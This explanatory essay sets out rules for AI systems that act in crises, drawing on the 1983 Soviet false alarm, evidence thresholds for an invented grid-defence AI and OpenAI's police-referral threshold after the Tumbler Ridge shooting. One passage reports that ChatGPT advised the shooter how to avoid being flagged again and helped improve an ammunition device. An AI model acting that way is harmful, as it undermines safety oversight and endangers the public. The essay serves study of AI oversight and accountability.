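# Rules for an AI that may act in a crisis: evidence, uncertainty, false signals, authority, records and responsibility

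## What must be settled besides accuracy?

A crisis decision is one with severe consequences that someone must make before anyone can fully establish the facts. A missile officer faces one when a screen shows a launch, as does a grid engineer who suspects that intruders have taken over the controls. AI systems can detect the danger, recommend a response or carry it out. Developers commonly judge such a system by its accuracy, meaning how often its output matches the truth on test cases. A good score does not settle how sure the system must be before it acts, what it should do when it is unsure, or who gave it permission to act. The Soviet nuclear false alarm of 1983, one of several in the Cold War, raised the same questions about a much simpler computer.

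### The false alarm of 26 September 1983

Oko was a Soviet satellite network that watched American missile fields for the heat of rocket motors. Soviet ground radars could detect warheads only once they rose above the horizon, which left the leadership perhaps 15 minutes to decide. The Soviet Union hoped the satellites would extend this to about 30 minutes, according to Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*. The military put Oko on combat duty in 1982. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, describes many spacecraft malfunctions and software problems in the programme. Of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days.

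Shortly after midnight on 26 September, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding the bunker near Moscow that received the satellites' data. A siren sounded and a red screen lit up with the word "launch". According to the data, a missile had left Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. Four more alerts followed, and the display changed from "launch" to "missile strike". Thirty years later, Petrov recalled in a BBC interview that the computer gave the alert its top reliability grade, "highest" (*Stanislav Petrov*, 2013).

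Petrov's job was to register a missile attack and report it to his superiors, and he could not launch anything himself. He told the BBC that the protocol tied the decision to the computer readouts and left it with the duty officer, and that no rule limited how long the officer could think. He had written that protocol, according to a 2004 interview in the Sun Journal, and he knew that it called for an immediate phone call. The political and military chiefs would then have had about 12 minutes to wake up, take in the report and decide on a counterattack. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), which draws mainly on David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand*, adds that the alerts also went automatically to the Soviet General Staff. Forden and colleagues treat this as only a possibility, which they infer from Petrov's later account, in which the staff seem to have been phoning him for more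 information.

Petrov had several reasons to doubt the warning, and they are not equally good. The main one was the number of missiles. His superiors had briefed him many times that an American attack would be massive. "When people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles," he told the Washington Post in 1999, as quoted in Sweeney's *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (2022). The inference was sensible but rested on a belief about American strategy. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* notes that a different officer might have taken the same five missiles for an attempt to kill the Soviet leadership. Petrov also knew that the system was new and relatively untested, according to Messmer's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025). He was also suspicious that the alert had passed all of the 28 or 29 required checks, because he was not sure a real signal could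 have done so under those circumstances.

The warning also lacked confirmation. A separate group of operators told Petrov that they had registered no missiles, though under the protocol their observations did not count. The ground radars showed nothing either, but that deserves less weight than it usually gets. If the radars could detect warheads only in about the last 15 minutes of a half-hour flight, they would have shown nothing at first during a real attack too, and Petrov had only 10 minutes to decide, according to Russia Matters.

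He phoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction. Some retellings have him doing nothing, but he himself described the call. The story often leaves out how much he was guessing. In 2004 he said he had been "not even close to 100 percent" sure, and thirty years after the event he put the odds at 50-50. He felt relief only 23 minutes later, when no missile had arrived.

The satellite had picked up sunlight. Forden and colleagues reconstructed the geometry and found that a straight line from Cosmos 1382, the satellite on watch, through Malmstrom would have pointed at the sun when the alarm went off. High clouds over the base probably reflected sunlight into the infrared sensors one after another, setting off repeated alerts. The designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight, but near the autumn equinox that angle produced the glare. The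 three call this their best guess, and it fits with Podvig's finding that later accounts blamed software that could not cope with reflections from the sun.

### Would a report of an attack have led to a launch?

The popular story that Petrov saved the world assumes that the Soviet Union would have launched its missiles if he had confirmed the attack. The BBC calls retaliation "almost certain" in the political climate of 1983. Brookings is slightly more cautious and says a strike "might well" have followed if another officer, or a control centre run by AI, had misread the signal.

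The evidence for near-certainty is thin. The claim assumes that the Soviet Union planned to launch on warning, which means firing its missiles after an alarm but before enemy warheads land. Podvig (2003) argues in *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch* that this was never the primary Soviet option. Oko and the radars had coverage gaps that made them a poor basis for it. The planners wanted to detect a massive attack and expected hours or days of rising tension beforehand in which to prepare their forces. Podvig described the steps from alarm to launch in an interview with Korducki (2025) in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*. The alert went up through several command centres to the General Staff and the national leadership. The leaders could then issue a preliminary command, which only enabled the system to transmit a launch order. The order itself would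 have waited for direct evidence of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

Podvig's argument is strong on what the plans were but weaker on what frightened leaders would have done with a confirmed report, three weeks after Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard. He and his co-authors wrote in 2000 that the arrangements for launch authority at the time were unclear. There is good evidence for the false alarm, the phone call and the role of sunlight, but not for the claim that a launch would certainly have followed. A confirmed report would still have been dangerous, because it would have given people a false belief and very little time to correct it.

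### Six matters a rule must settle

The 1983 alert was a false alarm, meaning a warning or action when there is no threat. The opposite error is a miss, meaning no warning or action when the threat is real. Accuracy figures give the frequency of each error but not how bad it would be, which has to be judged separately. According to Podvig, Soviet planners made such a judgment when they accepted that their system could not deal with a small attack, because they were confident that enough weapons would survive one to retaliate.

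A rule for any system that may act in a crisis has to settle six matters that remained open after the night in the bunker: evidence, uncertainty, whether signals are genuine, prior authority, records and responsibility.

Petrov's protocol specified where to look for evidence but, as far as he described it, not how much was enough. The signal's grade of "highest" was not the probability that missiles were in the air, which also depends on how rarely anyone launches a nuclear attack. He lacked an evidence threshold, meaning the probability, or the stated kind of proof, that a given action requires. The threshold can reasonably be much lower for waking a general than for firing a missile.

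Petrov also had no good way to report uncertainty. The protocol required an immediate call, nobody had told him how long he could think, and he was choosing between reporting an attack and reporting a malfunction. He reported a malfunction and, according to the Sun Journal, did so in a firm voice. The officer who took the call therefore heard a confident report from a man who thought the odds were about even. A better rule would have given Petrov a fallback, such as reporting the alert with his doubts and asking for a specified further check.

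Whether a signal is genuine is a separate question from how strong it is. In 1983, the warning on Petrov's screen became more serious as alerts accumulated, but all five came from one satellite and were caused by the same patch of sunlit cloud. This is a small example of common-cause failure, in which one fault or deception misleads several supposedly independent sources. That failure was accidental, but an adversary could cause one deliberately by spoofing, which means making a false signal look real in order to provoke or prevent an action.

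Prior authority is permission given before the crisis, by someone entitled to give it, for stated actions under stated conditions. It is unclear whether Petrov had permission to overrule the computer. The BBC calls his choice a breach of his instructions, but the same article also says the decision was his as duty officer. These are hard to reconcile, since an officer who must pass on whatever the computer shows has no authority to reject an alert. Before the siren went off, someone should have settled whether he had that authority.

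Petrov was officially reprimanded for not filling in his logbook as events unfolded, when he had an intercom in one hand and a telephone in the other. (Messmer writes that the reprimand was for not following protocol, but Petrov's own account suggests it was for the logbook.) The investigators had a point, since they needed to know what he saw and when, and memory is a poor substitute for a written record. The mistake was to make the busiest man in the room responsible for writing the decision record, which is the preserved account of what the system received, concluded and did, under which rule and on whose authority.

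Nobody seems to have been held responsible for the failure in a way that matched its causes. A senior commander first praised Petrov, and then investigators questioned him hard. He believed they wanted a scapegoat to avoid admitting that the military had rushed flawed hardware into service. The Sun Journal reports that assembly technicians in Moldova were blamed for other technical faults in the system. Petrov got no official recognition. He thought this was because, if he had, "someone would have had to take the rap", most likely including influential scientists who had designed the system.

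A better detector would have spared Petrov that false alarm, but it would not have removed the need for other rules. In 1984 the Soviet Union apparently began to use an additional satellite that saw the missile fields from a very different angle, so that at least one view would always be free of glare. This was an improvement, but one satellite might now show five launches while the other showed none, and the old instruction to trust the readout could not be followed in that case. Someone would still have to decide which view to believe and what to do in the meantime.

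A stronger objection is that a detector could become so good that such cases hardly ever come up. This has some force for evidence and uncertainty, but only a perfect detector would remove the problem, and nobody can demonstrate perfection on events that have almost never happened. Messmer argues that because little data from nuclear crises exists, an AI trained on other crises could misread a nuclear one. Tests on past signals also reveal little about a signal that an adversary has designed to defeat the detector. Authority, records and responsibility hardly depend on the error rate. Even a system that is always right needs permission to act, and if it leaves no record, nobody can check that it was right. Someone also has to answer for any harm it does while being right, such as cutting power to a hospital to stop a real attack.

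### Four degrees of delegation

How much these gaps matter depends on how much people have delegated to the AI. Most arrangements fit one of four degrees of delegation, which are easiest to tell apart by what happens when no human responds.

| Degree of delegation | What the AI does when it detects a threat | What happens if no human responds |
|---|---|---|
| The AI advises | Issues a warning or recommendation; people choose and carry out any action | Nothing |
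| The AI acts after approval | Prepares a specific action and waits for a yes | Nothing |
| The AI acts unless stopped | Announces the action and carries it out when a set time runs out | The action goes ahead |
| The AI acts alone | Carries out the action at once | Nobody had a chance to respond |

The big step is from requiring an operator's approval to letting the AI act unless the operator vetoes it. Designers may describe both arrangements as having a human in control, but if the operator is asleep, confused or cut off from the network, the AI can act only under the veto arrangement.

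Oko's computers advised, and people controlled every later step. Messmer writes that most military AI today also supports human decisions, but worries that people may lack the time and autonomy to assess what the system recommends. Under such pressure, human approval can become little more than a formality, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. Governments have begun to rule out some uses of AI. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the power to decide to launch a nuclear war. That agreement covers only one action. Most crisis decisions are less extreme, and for many of them there is a real case for letting a machine act quickly.

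### An invented case: the regional power grid

Suppose an AI monitors a regional power grid for attacks on its control systems. At the end of each hour, it uses that hour's data to decide whether to raise an alarm. It is also technically able to disconnect the grid. Disconnecting would stop an attacker from wrecking equipment that might take months to replace, but it would also leave homes, hospitals and water pumps without mains power until engineers could restore it. A false alarm that leads to disconnection therefore causes a needless blackout, and a miss leaves the attacker free to wreck the equipment.

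The invented figures are these:

- A real attack occurs in 1 window in 10,000. This is the base rate, or how often the feared event happens at all, before anyone considers an alarm.
- When there is an attack, the detector catches it 99% of the time.
- When there is no attack, the detector gives a false alarm in 0.1% of windows.

The 99% is the chance that an attack triggers an alarm, though it is easily misread as the chance that an alarm is real. To work out the second figure, the engineer on duty also needs the base rate and the false alarm rate. The figures also rest on assumptions that a real operator would have to defend. One is that every quiet hour is equally likely to set off the detector, although a storm or a botched software update could trip it for several hours running. Another is that the attacker has not studied the detector.

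## How much evidence should be required before the AI acts?

Whoever writes the rule for the grid AI needs both the probability that an attack is under way, given what the detector shows, and the threshold that probability must reach before the AI disconnects the grid.

### What one alarm is worth

A million of the hourly windows cover about 114 years of operation. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, attackers strike in 100 of them. The detector catches 99% of attacks, so it raises 99 true alarms and misses one attack. It also sounds in 0.1% of the 999,900 windows without an attack, which adds about 1,000 false alarms. The engineers therefore see about 1,099 alarms, of which 99 are real, so the chance that any one alarm means an attack is 9.0%.

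This is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives:

P(attack, given an alarm) = (0.0001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.001) = 0.000099 ÷ 0.0010989 ≈ 9.0%

The alarm has raised the probability of an attack about 900-fold, from 0.01% to 9.0%. But an attack is still unlikely, because attacks are so rare to begin with.

The effect of a second detector is easier to work out in odds, meaning the number of attacks for each non-attack. Before any alarm, the odds are 1 to 9,999. An alarm is 990 times as likely in an attack as in a quiet hour (99% divided by 0.1%), so it multiplies the odds by 990, to about 0.099 to 1, which is the same 9.0% probability. If a fully independent detector of the same quality also sounds, its alarm multiplies the odds by 990 again, to about 98 to 1, or a 99.0% probability of an attack.

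Requiring both alarms means missing more attacks, because both detectors must catch each one. Over the million windows, they would together miss about two attacks instead of one, but false alarms would fall from about 1,000 to one. This result depends mostly on the detectors being fully independent, meaning that a false alarm from one doesn't make a false alarm from the other more likely. A shared sensor or a single storm could make that untrue.

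The base rate is the least certain input. If attacks came in 1 window in 1,000, a single alarm would mean a 50% chance of attack, but if they came in 1 in 100,000, the chance would be about 1%. Records help only a little. A year without an attack would nearly rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000, but such a year would have a 42% chance of occurring at 1 in 10,000 and a 92% chance at 1 in 100,000, so the operator could not confidently choose between those two rates. The rate also changes with events. An alarm deserves more weight in a week when a hostile state has threatened the grid than in an ordinary week, but someone has to decide how much more.

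### How the threshold follows from the costs

Let F be the cost of acting when there is no threat and B the net loss avoided by acting when there is one. Suppose, for now, that the AI can only disconnect the whole grid or do nothing, and let p be the probability of an attack. Disconnecting then brings an expected saving of p × B and an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. It is the better choice when the saving is larger:

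p × B > (1 − p) × F

p × (F + B) > F

p > F ÷ (F + B)

The right-hand side of the last line is the threshold, p*. If the two stakes are equal (F = B), p* is 50%. If acting in a real attack prevents 20 times as much harm as a needless blackout causes (B = 20F), p* is 1 ÷ 21, or 4.8%.

B is a net figure and is easy to overstate. Suppose a blackout causes a loss of 1 unit and an attack that nobody stops causes a loss of 21. If the AI disconnects in time, the region still suffers the blackout, so the saving is 20 units, not 21. If disconnecting stops only half of attacks, the expected loss after acting is 1 unit for the blackout plus 10.5 for the attacks that succeed anyway, and the saving drops to 9.5 units. The threshold rises to 9.5%, which a single alarm no longer meets.

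| Net loss avoided in a real attack | Threshold p* | Is one alarm (9.0%) enough? | Are two independent alarms (99.0%) enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the cost of a needless blackout | 90.9% | No | Yes |
| Equal to it | 50% | No | Yes |
| 10 times as large | 9.1% | No, but only just | Yes |
| 20 times as large | 4.8% | Yes | Yes |

In the bottom row, the AI would disconnect the grid on every alarm, including almost nine false alarms a year. The arithmetic supports this: in a typical run of eleven alarms, ten needless blackouts do 10F of harm and the one justified blackout prevents 20F. If the result still seems reckless, F is probably wrong. Nine blackouts in a year probably do more than nine times the harm of one, since hospitals run down their generators, the public loses patience, and sooner or later an engineer switches the AI off. A designer who estimates F from a single blackout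 will therefore set it too low for a rule that causes nine a year.

Each action also needs its own evidence threshold. Phoning a supervisor causes so little disruption that a 1% chance of attack could justify it. Partial and reversible measures require an intermediate level of evidence, and they are often better than either of the choices assumed here.

### Thresholds in words

Most institutions that make grave decisions under uncertainty state how much evidence they require in words, not numbers. In civil cases, common-law courts ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, a standard that English lawyers call the balance of probabilities and American lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence. That matches p* = 50%, and it makes sense if wrongly making a defendant pay is about as bad as wrongly turning a claimant away.

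In criminal cases the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Judges generally refuse to put a figure on this, but William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If he meant that one wrongful conviction is as bad as ten wrongful acquittals, then F = 10B and the threshold is 91%. When the legal scholar C. M. A. McCauliff surveyed American federal judges in the early 1980s, their average answer was about 90%, though individual judges differed widely.

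President Obama's Presidential Policy Guidance of May 2013 covered drone strikes and raids against terrorism suspects outside the United States and outside "areas of active hostilities". Before a lethal strike, officials needed "near certainty" that the target was present and that no non-combatants would be injured or killed. The guidance gave no percentage for either condition.

A strike in January 2015 exposed a weakness in that standard. It hit an al-Qaeda compound near the Afghanistan-Pakistan border and killed two hostages, Warren Weinstein and Giovanni Lo Porto. Obama said afterwards that hundreds of hours of surveillance had given no reason to think civilians were there. The officials may honestly have been near certain, but captors hide hostages, so the surveillance would have looked much the same whether or not any were inside. Evidence that is equally likely either way doesn't change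 the odds, however much of it analysts collect.

The standard also proved easy to change, and no president who changed it had to state the old or new probability. President Trump replaced the guidance in 2017 and reportedly required only "reasonable certainty" that the target was present. The Biden administration later found that officials had often also accepted reasonable certainty that civilian men would not be killed, while still requiring near certainty for women and children. Biden restored near certainty in 2022, but the second Trump administration loosened the limits again, according to press reports in early 2025.

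A number would have forced them to, and it can also separate 4.8% from 9.0%, which no common phrase can do. But a number is only as good as the estimates behind it, and "9.0%" sounds far more certain than a guessed base rate allows. A bare probability may also leave out something courts care about, which is evidence about the particular person. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. The chance that any given spectator sneaked in is 50.1%, yet few people think the organisers should win a claim against a man merely because he was in the stands.

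An auditor can enforce a numerical standard by checking the AI's estimates over many cases. If the AI disconnects 100 times at a stated probability of 90%, about 90 of those attacks should turn out to be real. For rare events, this check could take longer than the grid's lifetime, and one mistaken blackout does not prove that a 90% estimate was wrong. A verbal standard works better in a single case, provided that someone independent can demand reasons. Judges and appeal courts do this in criminal cases. For the near-certainty standard, the role fell mainly to the executive branch, which wrote the rule, applied it and could rewrite it.

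People can game both kinds of rule. An operator who wants to act can nudge the base rate or the cost of a blackout until the estimate clears the threshold. Officials working under a verbal rule can get the same result by stretching "imminent" or narrowing the definition of a civilian. A combination is harder to game. The grid rule could require both a calculated probability above p* and alarms from two detectors that share no sensors or network connections. An inspector can verify the second condition from a wiring diagram, without trusting anyone's estimate.

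### OpenAI's threshold and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

OpenAI also used a threshold stated in words to decide when to tell the police about a ChatGPT user. In June 2025 its automated system flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, who had described scenes of gun violence over several days. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that about a dozen employees discussed the case and some urged senior managers to alert the Canadian police. The company did not alert them, and a spokeswoman said the account did not meet its threshold for a referral, a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

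OpenAI banned the account and told no one outside the company. Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* cites a Mother Jones report that the ban followed a discussion of attacking a famous real shopping mall. If so, the conversations had gone beyond pure fantasy, though that alone does not show that an attack was imminent.

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home, then an education assistant and five pupils at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, and then herself. The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) reports that 27 people were injured and calls the attack Canada's deadliest school shooting since 1989. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the attack, the force confirmed in the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*.

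As The Next Web argues, detection worked on Van Rootselaar's first account and the failure came afterwards, but OpenAI's system for spotting banned users who return missed her second account. The company found it only after the police had published her name. Mother Jones reported that on this second account ChatGPT advised her on how to avoid being flagged again, and in November it added that the chatbot had praised an ammunition device she had made and helped to improve it. OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the November report, according to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026).

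#### The revised criteria

Sixteen days after the attack, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the original decision in a letter to Canadian ministers. She wrote that reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning" in what they could see at the time. OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user planning violence may never mention the target, the means and the timing in a chat. It had brought in mental health and behavioural experts to help with difficult cases. She wrote that under the new protocol the company would refer the June 2025 account to the police. She promised a direct point of contact for the Canadian police and periodic reviews of the thresholds in the automated systems.

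O'Leary dated the work with outside experts to "several months" earlier, so at least the start of it was probably before the shooting. When a company loosens its reporting threshold, some accounts it decided not to report under the old rule may qualify under the new one, so someone has to review them again. The Canadian AI minister's office says OpenAI has since reviewed past cases, but there is no public sign that anyone re-examined this account before February.

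OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the current procedure. Automated tools flag conversations, and trained staff read them in context. A small number of cases then go to a deeper investigation with structured criteria, and the company notifies the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The wording of this threshold has hardly changed; the most important revision is to the evidence that reviewers will accept as meeting it.

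#### Law and litigation since the attack

Canadian law did not require OpenAI to call the police, and in April 2026 The Next Web still described all of the company's changes as voluntary. The justice minister, Sean Fraser, had already warned that regulation could follow if OpenAI did not act quickly, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI promises Canada tighter safety protocols*. On 10 June the government introduced Bill C-34, which would impose a "duty to act responsibly" on chatbot companies, as Ridder reports in *AI safety advocates say bill a good ‘first step’ on regulation* (2026). The bill's full title, given in Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), indicates that it would also create a Digital Safety Commission.

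The bill was still not law in late September. CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026) lists crisis protocols for conversations about suicide or violence and measures to reduce harmful chatbot output, but mentions no duty to report a user to the police. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, also asked for changes to the Criminal Code. Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, thought the bill and existing offences would be enough.

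The lawsuits against OpenAI began in March, when the mother of a badly wounded 12-year-old sued in British Columbia. Victims and relatives filed seven cases in April. In September, Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* counted 37 claims in all. Some plaintiffs say that Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, controlled the decision on whether to tell the police. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026).

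British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 21 September in federal court in San Francisco. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge* reports that the province alleges negligence, aiding and abetting a mass shooting, and liability for a defective product. According to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, OpenAI's privacy policy for users in Canada allowed but did not require the company to share data with authorities to protect the public. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI is liable for staying silent. It is also uncertain whether the province will continue the suit, because its government lost an election, and on 19 November Sharma was asking the incoming premier to confirm that he would proceed.

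#### The case for reporting more, and the case for reporting less

Those who want more reports can point to the deaths of an education assistant and five children, and to employees who saw the danger eight months earlier. Altman apologised for not alerting the police. A report need not lead to an arrest. Police can compare it with what they already know about a person, which a reviewer in San Francisco cannot do. The company's uncertainty is therefore a poor reason not to report if the police could easily reduce it.

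The opposing case rests on people the public rarely hears about, who write alarming things but do not act on them. OpenAI argued internally that over-enforcement also causes harm, such as distress to a young person and their family when police arrive unannounced. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, again relaying the Wall Street Journal, describes a Texas teenager who role-played a shooting at his own school, with a map of the building and photographs of himself holding a gun. OpenAI did not report him. That looks like a serious gamble, and most people would surely have wanted OpenAI to call the police, but employees knew of no violence by him since.

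Too many reports could also overwhelm the police. YouTube's head of UK public policy told the public inquiry into the 2024 Southport stabbings that reporting every piece of hate speech the site removes would be impractical, according to LBC's *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears*. The inquiry's barrister was openly sceptical. YouTube's situation is also only loosely comparable to OpenAI's, because hateful comments are far more common than conversations that a trained reviewer takes for planned murder. Bruno (2026), in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, accepts that a blanket duty to report would overwhelm the police and threaten privacy, but objects equally to a threshold set by the company that nobody outside it can examine.

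Child-safety reporting shows that large volumes of reports are possible when the system is built for them. OpenAI made 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. But an illegal image is itself evidence of a crime, whereas a violent conversation is only a clue to what someone may do later. A better detector can reduce misses or false alarms without increasing the other, while moving a threshold only exchanges one for the other. In early tests, a new OpenAI image classifier flagged 48% fewer images and found the same number of abusive ones, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026).

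### What can one known miss show?

Suppose OpenAI's reviewers had looked at 20 accounts as worrying as Van Rootselaar's and reported none of them, and one user had gone on to kill. The chance of an attack from such an account would be about 5%. With 2,000 such accounts, the chance would be 0.05%. The public facts of Tumbler Ridge would be the same in both cases.

Suppose, for illustration, that preventing a school shooting is worth 1,000 needless police visits. The threshold for reporting is then 1 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.1%. At that threshold, OpenAI should have reported all 20 accounts in the first case and none of the 2,000 in the second, unless it could tell them apart.

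B also depends on what the police would have done. British Columbia asserts that one telephone call "could have prevented the tragedy", but nobody knows whether it would have. The Southport attacker had been referred three times to Prevent, the British counter-terrorism programme, before he killed three girls. If one report in five led to a successful intervention, B would fall from 1,000 visits to 200 and the threshold would rise to about 0.5%.

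The miss shows a gap in OpenAI's old rule, but not how often the rule failed. If reviewers were looking for a stated target, means and time, they would tend to catch people who announced their full plans, and there is little reason to expect most attackers to do that. Loosening the requirement was sensible even without statistics on how often it failed. But a single terrible case is a bad guide to how far to loosen it, because the harmless people a looser rule would flag don't make the news.

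OpenAI had typically referred about 15 to 30 users a year to law enforcement, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources, but it made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 alone, as Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. If the two figures count the same thing, the annual rate has risen more than 25-fold. OpenAI says the referrals are disrupting violent plots, but Rijo notes that it did not publish how many conversations they came from or how many led to arrests or charges.

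One of the two news reports OpenAI cited in support is about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. He spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from the boy. His lawyer denies his guilt and complains that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved the boy, but it may also have jailed a man who would never have harmed him.

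To judge the threshold, an outsider would need to know how many accounts the automated system flagged, how many of those human reviewers examined, how many the company referred to the police, and what the police found in each case. The number of unreported users who later became violent is the hardest figure to get, because OpenAI will seldom learn of such cases unless the police tell the company or an attacker becomes famous. An independent auditor could at least re-examine a random sample of the cases that reviewers closed. OpenAI has promised a safety report in early 2027 covering the second half of 2026, but according to Rijo it has not committed to particular metrics.

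OpenAI gave the chat logs to the RCMP but refused to show them to the province, according to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*. Until a court or an inquiry reads the logs, outsiders have to rely on leaks to judge whether "credible and imminent" was a bad threshold or a reasonable one that managers applied badly.

### Can anyone put a price on a catastrophe?

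The formula requires F and B to be measured on a common scale, which many people will find offensive or impossible. It could mean deciding how many frightened families equal one murdered child. Neither has a market price, and a made-up figure can make a decision look more scientific than it is.

The usual reply is that any threshold p* already implies a ratio between the net loss that a justified blackout avoids (B) and the harm of a needless one (F). Rearranging the formula gives B ÷ F = (1 − p*) ÷ p*. A rule that lets the AI disconnect the grid at 50% treats the two as equally bad. At 5%, the avoided loss counts for 19 times as much as the needless blackout, and at 99%, the needless blackout counts for 99 times as much as the avoided loss. Once the AI has a threshold, an operator who refuses to discuss the ratio has still chosen one, probably without noticing.

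The arithmetic is correct, but it does not prove that every rule is a hidden weighing of harms. A regulator who takes the threat of an attack seriously might still forbid the AI to disconnect the grid at any probability, because she distrusts its estimates. Some rules also protect people from having their interests traded against other people's at all. The innocent user who gets a police visit is usually not one of the people the visit might protect, so adding F and B as if one person bore both can hide unfairness. These are good reasons to limit what the formula may decide, but they do not justify leaving the harms unexamined where the AI is still allowed to act.

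Calling a catastrophe infinitely bad does not help either. If B is infinite and F is not, the threshold is zero, and the AI should disconnect the grid at the faintest suspicion, even if that means doing so every day. If both are infinite, F ÷ (F + B) is undefined.

Launching nuclear missiles on warning shows why B needs more scrutiny than the harm from a false alarm. Launching on a false alarm would start a nuclear war. The benefit of launching in a real attack is much less obvious, since firing back does not stop warheads already in flight. If the launch would save nothing, the threshold is 100%, and if it would only add to the dead, no amount of evidence could justify it. Defenders of launch on warning can answer that the readiness to fire deters attacks. That benefit comes from having the policy, though, and deterrence has already failed once real missiles are on the way.

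For less extreme actions, a rough range for the relative harm of the possible outcomes is often enough. With two independent alarms and a 99.0% chance of attack, disconnecting is the better choice unless a needless blackout is more than about 98 times as bad as the net loss avoided by stopping an attack. With one alarm and a 9.0% chance, disconnecting is better only if that net loss is more than about ten times as bad as a needless blackout. A regulator who cannot say whether stopping an attack is worth five blackouts or fifty can therefore still approve disconnection on two independent alarms, but she needs a narrower range to decide what the AI should do when only one sounds.

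## What should the AI do when it is unsure?

When only one detector sounds, the chance of an attack on the grid is 9.0%. An AI that can only disconnect everything or do nothing has to respond as though an attack is either happening or not. A better rule gives the AI other options, and the best option depends partly on why it is unsure.

### Chance, ignorance and novelty

Statisticians call doubt that is due to chance aleatoric uncertainty. Even engineers who knew every rate exactly could not predict which quiet hours would set off the detector, just as knowing that a coin is fair does not reveal the next toss. Epistemic uncertainty is doubt that comes from a lack of knowledge. Uncertainty about the grid's base rate is an example, and better intelligence about attackers would reduce it.

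The system may also face a situation unlike anything in its tests, a problem researchers call distribution shift. Suppose the operator installs a new type of transformer that sends control messages the detector registers as unusual. The 99% and 0.1% figures came from tests on the old equipment, so nobody knows what they would be on the new. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) gives a more everyday example. A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, may wrongly answer whether a pound of feathers is heavier than a pound of lead, because the question rarely appears in that form in its training data.

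A single confidence score can hide this third kind of doubt. Many detectors divide 100% between the answers their designers provided, here "attack" and "no attack". If messages from the new transformer look a little more like past attacks than like past normal traffic, the detector may report a 97% chance of attack even though the messages resemble neither. The score compares the two answers and cannot show that both fit badly. Oko's computers made a similar error in 1983, when they gave their top reliability grade to a missile warning caused by sunlit clouds.

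Engineers can measure novelty separately, for instance by comparing each hour's data with stored examples and flagging any hour that resembles none of them. When an hour is flagged, the 97% may be meaningless, so the AI should not compare it with a threshold. More readings from the same detector will not help much until someone has tested it on the new equipment.

### Calibration

Calibration is how closely an AI's stated confidence matches how often its statements prove true. Suppose an AI issues 200 storm forecasts, 100 at 20% and 100 at 80%. It is well calibrated if storms follow about 20 of the 20% forecasts and about 80 of the 80% forecasts. If storms follow 50 of each, the average forecast of 50% still matches the overall rate, but anyone relying on either figure would be badly misled. Kalai and colleagues take this distinction from the statistician A. P. Dawid, whose stricter test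 requires a match at every stated probability.

A calibrated system can still be useless. If the grid AI reported the base rate of attack, 0.01%, every hour, it would be perfectly calibrated but would never warn anyone. Calibration also describes an average over past cases. An AI can be well calibrated over a whole year and far too confident during storms, so an auditor has to check storms separately and cannot check conditions that have not yet occurred.

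### Getting a system to abstain

The simplest method is a confidence cut-off: the system answers when its confidence is above, say, 90%, and otherwise reports the case as uncertain. This method is only as reliable as the confidence scores. The detector that gives 97% confidence to unfamiliar messages would still answer them.

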